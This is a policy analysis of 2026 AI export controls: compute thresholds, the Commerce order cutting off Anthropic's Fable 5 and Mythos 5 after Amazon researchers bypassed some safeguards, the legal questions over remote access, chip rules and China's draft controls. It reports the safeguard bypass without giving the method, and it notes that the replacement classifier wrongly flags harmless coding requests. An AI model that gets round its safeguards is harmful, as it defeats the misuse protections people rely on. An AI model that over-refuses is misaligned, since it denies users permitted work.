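By then the rule would have missed many of the models it was meant to cover. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by three-quarters each year, a model that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 would take about 6 × 10^24 two years later. Officials would then have to lower the threshold 16-fold to keep covering models of that strength. The exemption tied to open-weight models could only reduce the number of models covered.

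Compute still has an advantage for an export office because a company can estimate it before training begins. The company then knows in advance whether it will need a licence, a warning Anthropic did not have in June 2026.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of vetted partners for defensive cyber work. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's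 *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both this account and Anthropic's, in which the bypass was narrow and revealed only minor flaws. Anthropic also said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

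At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

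Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department privately tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. BIS had sent such letters to Nvidia about selling chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes this use of the letters as fairly regular but the breadth of the letter to Anthropic as unprecedented.

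On June 26, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline.

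Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. This makes sense if officials were judging the users, because they could vet 100 organisations but not Fable 5's customers. It is harder to see why a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards justified cutting off Mythos 5's vetted users, who already had a less restricted version.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards. That percentage covers only one technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would stop others. The new classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often.

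The controls ended because Anthropic had improved the safeguards and made three promises, not because anyone had found the underlying model less capable. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists the promises: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on release standards, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order, points out that he set no criteria for reimposing them.

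### What each side argued

Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing they didn't already have. In its tests, several weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws that Amazon reported Fable 5 had found. Amazon's report also contained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, which all eight models that Anthropic tried could also produce, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

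This is strong evidence about the flaws in the report, though Anthropic ran the tests itself. It is weaker evidence about the technique, which might also have worked on flaws that weaker models could not find. Anthropic says the technique did not unlock any ability unique to Mythos, but its announcement includes no results for harder flaws.

Lutnick's broader stated concern was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. A foreign intelligence service could spend months looking for a better technique than Amazon's. But to justify the order on these grounds, officials would need evidence that such a service could get past the safeguards and gain something it could not get from other models. They would also need to show a higher probability of harm than for an ordinary delay, because a recall is so disruptive when, by Anthropic's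 account, hundreds of millions of people could use the model.

In July, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reported that when a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was CAISI's job. That answer is hard to reconcile with Transformer's report that CAISI's tests had little influence on the decision. Kessler also confirmed that there had been no interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but BIS does not need their approval to send an "is informed" letter.

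Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had asked Lutnick for the underlying evaluations on June 18. In the letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability. The government did not publish even the order itself, which became public through Bloomberg. It appears never to have released:

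- the technical evaluations behind the order
- any comparison of Fable 5 with other models
- evidence that a foreign intelligence service had used, or tried to use, either model
- the standard that Anthropic had to meet to get the controls lifted
- the detailed terms of Anthropic's promises.

Without this evidence, outsiders cannot rule out a political motive. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Neither point shows why Lutnick acted, and the government could have had a real security concern as well as a bad relationship with the company.

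### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used it. The other, section 744.22 of the export regulations, allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

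**Models as technology.** Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Instructions for making a missile part clearly fit this definition, but it is much less obvious that a general-purpose language model does. Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick never specified which controlled items Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were necessary for. Rozenshtein suggests that some outputs could qualify, such as information needed to use software for cyberattacks. That would support controlling those outputs, but it wouldn't support blocking unrelated uses, such as a foreign customer asking the model to summarise a contract.

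**Remote access as an export.** Customers use Fable 5 by sending requests to servers and getting answers back, so its weights never leave those servers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies still rely on, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside its export controls. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology. The bill suggests that many members thought BIS lacked that power, though Congress can also pass a law just to settle a doubt.

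The government's best reply may be that a foreign company could collect enough of a model's answers to train its own model, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to ordinary software. Giving a foreign national in the United States a program's source code, the version that people write, can be a deemed export. But giving them the object code, the version that the computer runs, is not, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. By that logic, the possibility of extracting a model's abilities should not make every use of the model an export.

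Distillation probably threatens AI developers more than this kind of reconstruction threatens software companies, so the comparison doesn't fully settle the matter. But the threat comes from customers who send huge numbers of requests, and limiting the number of requests would address it without cutting off everyone else.

**Worldwide reach.** Section 744.22 covers military intelligence users in particular countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick's order covered foreign nationals from every country, so an engineer in Canada needed the same permission as a Russian intelligence officer. Officials could argue that a narrower order would be easy to evade, because a user in Moscow can appear to be in Toronto. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the order, makes the same point about location but also notes that the order did not stop an American from forwarding the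 model's answers abroad. A worldwide order would therefore block far more ordinary users than a narrow one, but a spy with an American accomplice could still get around it.

The department's case for export controls is strongest for the model's weights, because copying them to a foreign server would transfer the whole model, and much weaker for ordinary online use.

On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington, arguing that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, apparently before any judge had ruled on its objections.

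The department can therefore still threaten to use the same power. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee that BIS could restrict the spread of a model if its developer did not follow the process in Executive Order 14409. Mayer Brown suggests a more predictable approach, in which BIS would identify the technical features of a model that concern it and publish a temporary control based on them. Other developers could then check their models before release.

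### Export law's own counterfactual test

Export law already has a procedure for judging whether a restriction would be effective. Under Part 768 of the export regulations, the Commerce Department can determine that an item has foreign availability if the country in question can get one of comparable quality from a source outside the United States, in quantities large enough to make the American control ineffective.

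Nothing public suggests that the department carried out this procedure for Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Here is how it might have turned out for China, depending on whether officials looked at the ability shown in Amazon's report or at the whole underlying model:

| Condition | Ability shown in Amazon's report | Whole underlying model |
|---|---|---|
| Source outside the US | Kimi K2.7 | Kimi K3, released in July |
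| Obtainable in China | Yes, from a Chinese company | Yes, from a Chinese company |
| Comparable quality | Yes, in Anthropic's tests | Probably not |
| Sufficient quantity | Probably | Does not matter if the quality is too low |

The "probably not" comes from the joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, in which Kimi K3 fully exploited none of 41 browser flaws and leading American models averaged 20. So Anthropic could be right that the bypass added nothing, and the government could also be right that China had no equivalent of the underlying model, because they were comparing different things.

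The requirement for a foreign source would also exclude seven of the eight models that reproduced the exploit demonstration, because they were American, leaving only Kimi K2.7. Excluding American products makes sense for machine tools, because the government can restrict every American supplier at once. But in June 2026 the government left GPT-5.5 unrestricted, and foreigners could use it. A comparison that excluded GPT-5.5 would have made the order look more useful than it was. The AI Diffusion Rule handled this better, because its exemption took account of the best open-weight model from any country.

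Anyone with an AI model's weights can also copy them as often as they like, whereas a factory can run out of machine tools. The supply of chips limits how many copies they can run, and the United States also tries to control that supply.

### Tests of Chinese models and chip controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China partly to stop Chinese developers from training and running the strongest models. There is little public evidence that tests of Chinese models have shaped this policy, though they might seem a natural way to judge whether it works.

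When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the first of these controls in October 2022, it judged that foreign militaries and intelligence services would use advanced AI for military planning, electronic warfare and surveillance. This judgement was not based on a measurement of any model. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy on some chips for China, replacing a presumption that BIS would refuse a licence with a case-by-case review.

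The chip rule of November 2026 tightened the controls again by requiring a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Its stated aim is to make it harder for those companies to train advanced models on American chips, but its summary mentions no test of any Chinese model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive.

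The rule's threshold is a quantity of hardware. Morrison Foerster reports that it applies once a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations would take them more than ten years:

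> 10^26 ÷ (750 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds

A run of 10^25 operations would take about one year. The threshold has the same weakness as the one in the AI Diffusion Rule, because better training methods would let a company build a stronger model with the same chips.

Officials may have used classified assessments of Chinese models in writing these rules. Outsiders can only draw inferences from public tests, and the same result can support opposite conclusions. UK AISI found that the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber. A supporter of chip controls could say this gap shows the controls are holding China back, while a critic could say a gap of a few months shows the controls have failed.

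To choose between these readings, officials would need to know how far behind Chinese developers would be if they could buy all the chips they wanted. Suppose they trail by seven months now. The controls have added four months to that gap if the developers would otherwise have trailed by three, and nothing if they would have trailed by seven anyway. CAISI's test scores would be the same in both cases. Distillation makes the effect of the controls even harder to estimate, since a developer that learns from an American model's outputs may need fewer chips to reach a given score.

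Tests of a single copy also miss how chips affect the number of copies a country can run. Two countries with equally capable models would get the same capability score, even if one could run ten times as many copies and so attack ten times as many networks at once. Rosen and Covino's proposal to tie warning signs to export controls in advance would at least make officials state which results matter.

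### China's draft controls

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not using one through a website, app or programming interface. It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers.

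On remote access, this is the reverse of Lutnick's order:

| Control | What it restricts | Foreigners' online use of a model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | Exporting the weights of closed models above 10^26 operations, unless a stronger open-weight model exists | Not covered | Never enforced, removed in November 2026 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order | Giving any foreign national access to two named models | Covered | Withdrawn on June 30, 2026 |
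| November 2026 chip rule | Supplying chips to data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale | Not covered | In force |
| China's draft | Exporting 23 listed technologies, including by deploying restricted models overseas | Not covered | Draft, with advance registration of exports |

China's line is easier for companies to follow, because a developer knows when it installs a model on a foreign server but may not know the nationality of someone who opens its website. The ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse, but the line helps less with that, because a foreign criminal could still use a restricted model online. Such a control does more to stop a country's technology from being copied than to stop attackers from using it.

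The draft could also affect American judgements about marginal risk. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing, which suggests that developers would still need permission to release some new open-weight models. Testers compare closed American models with the strongest free alternatives, which include Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. If Beijing held back the next such model, this baseline would rise more slowly, and an American restriction on a closed model would protect people for longer. The effect may be small, since the ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. In the meantime, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, which gives Beijing notice of them.
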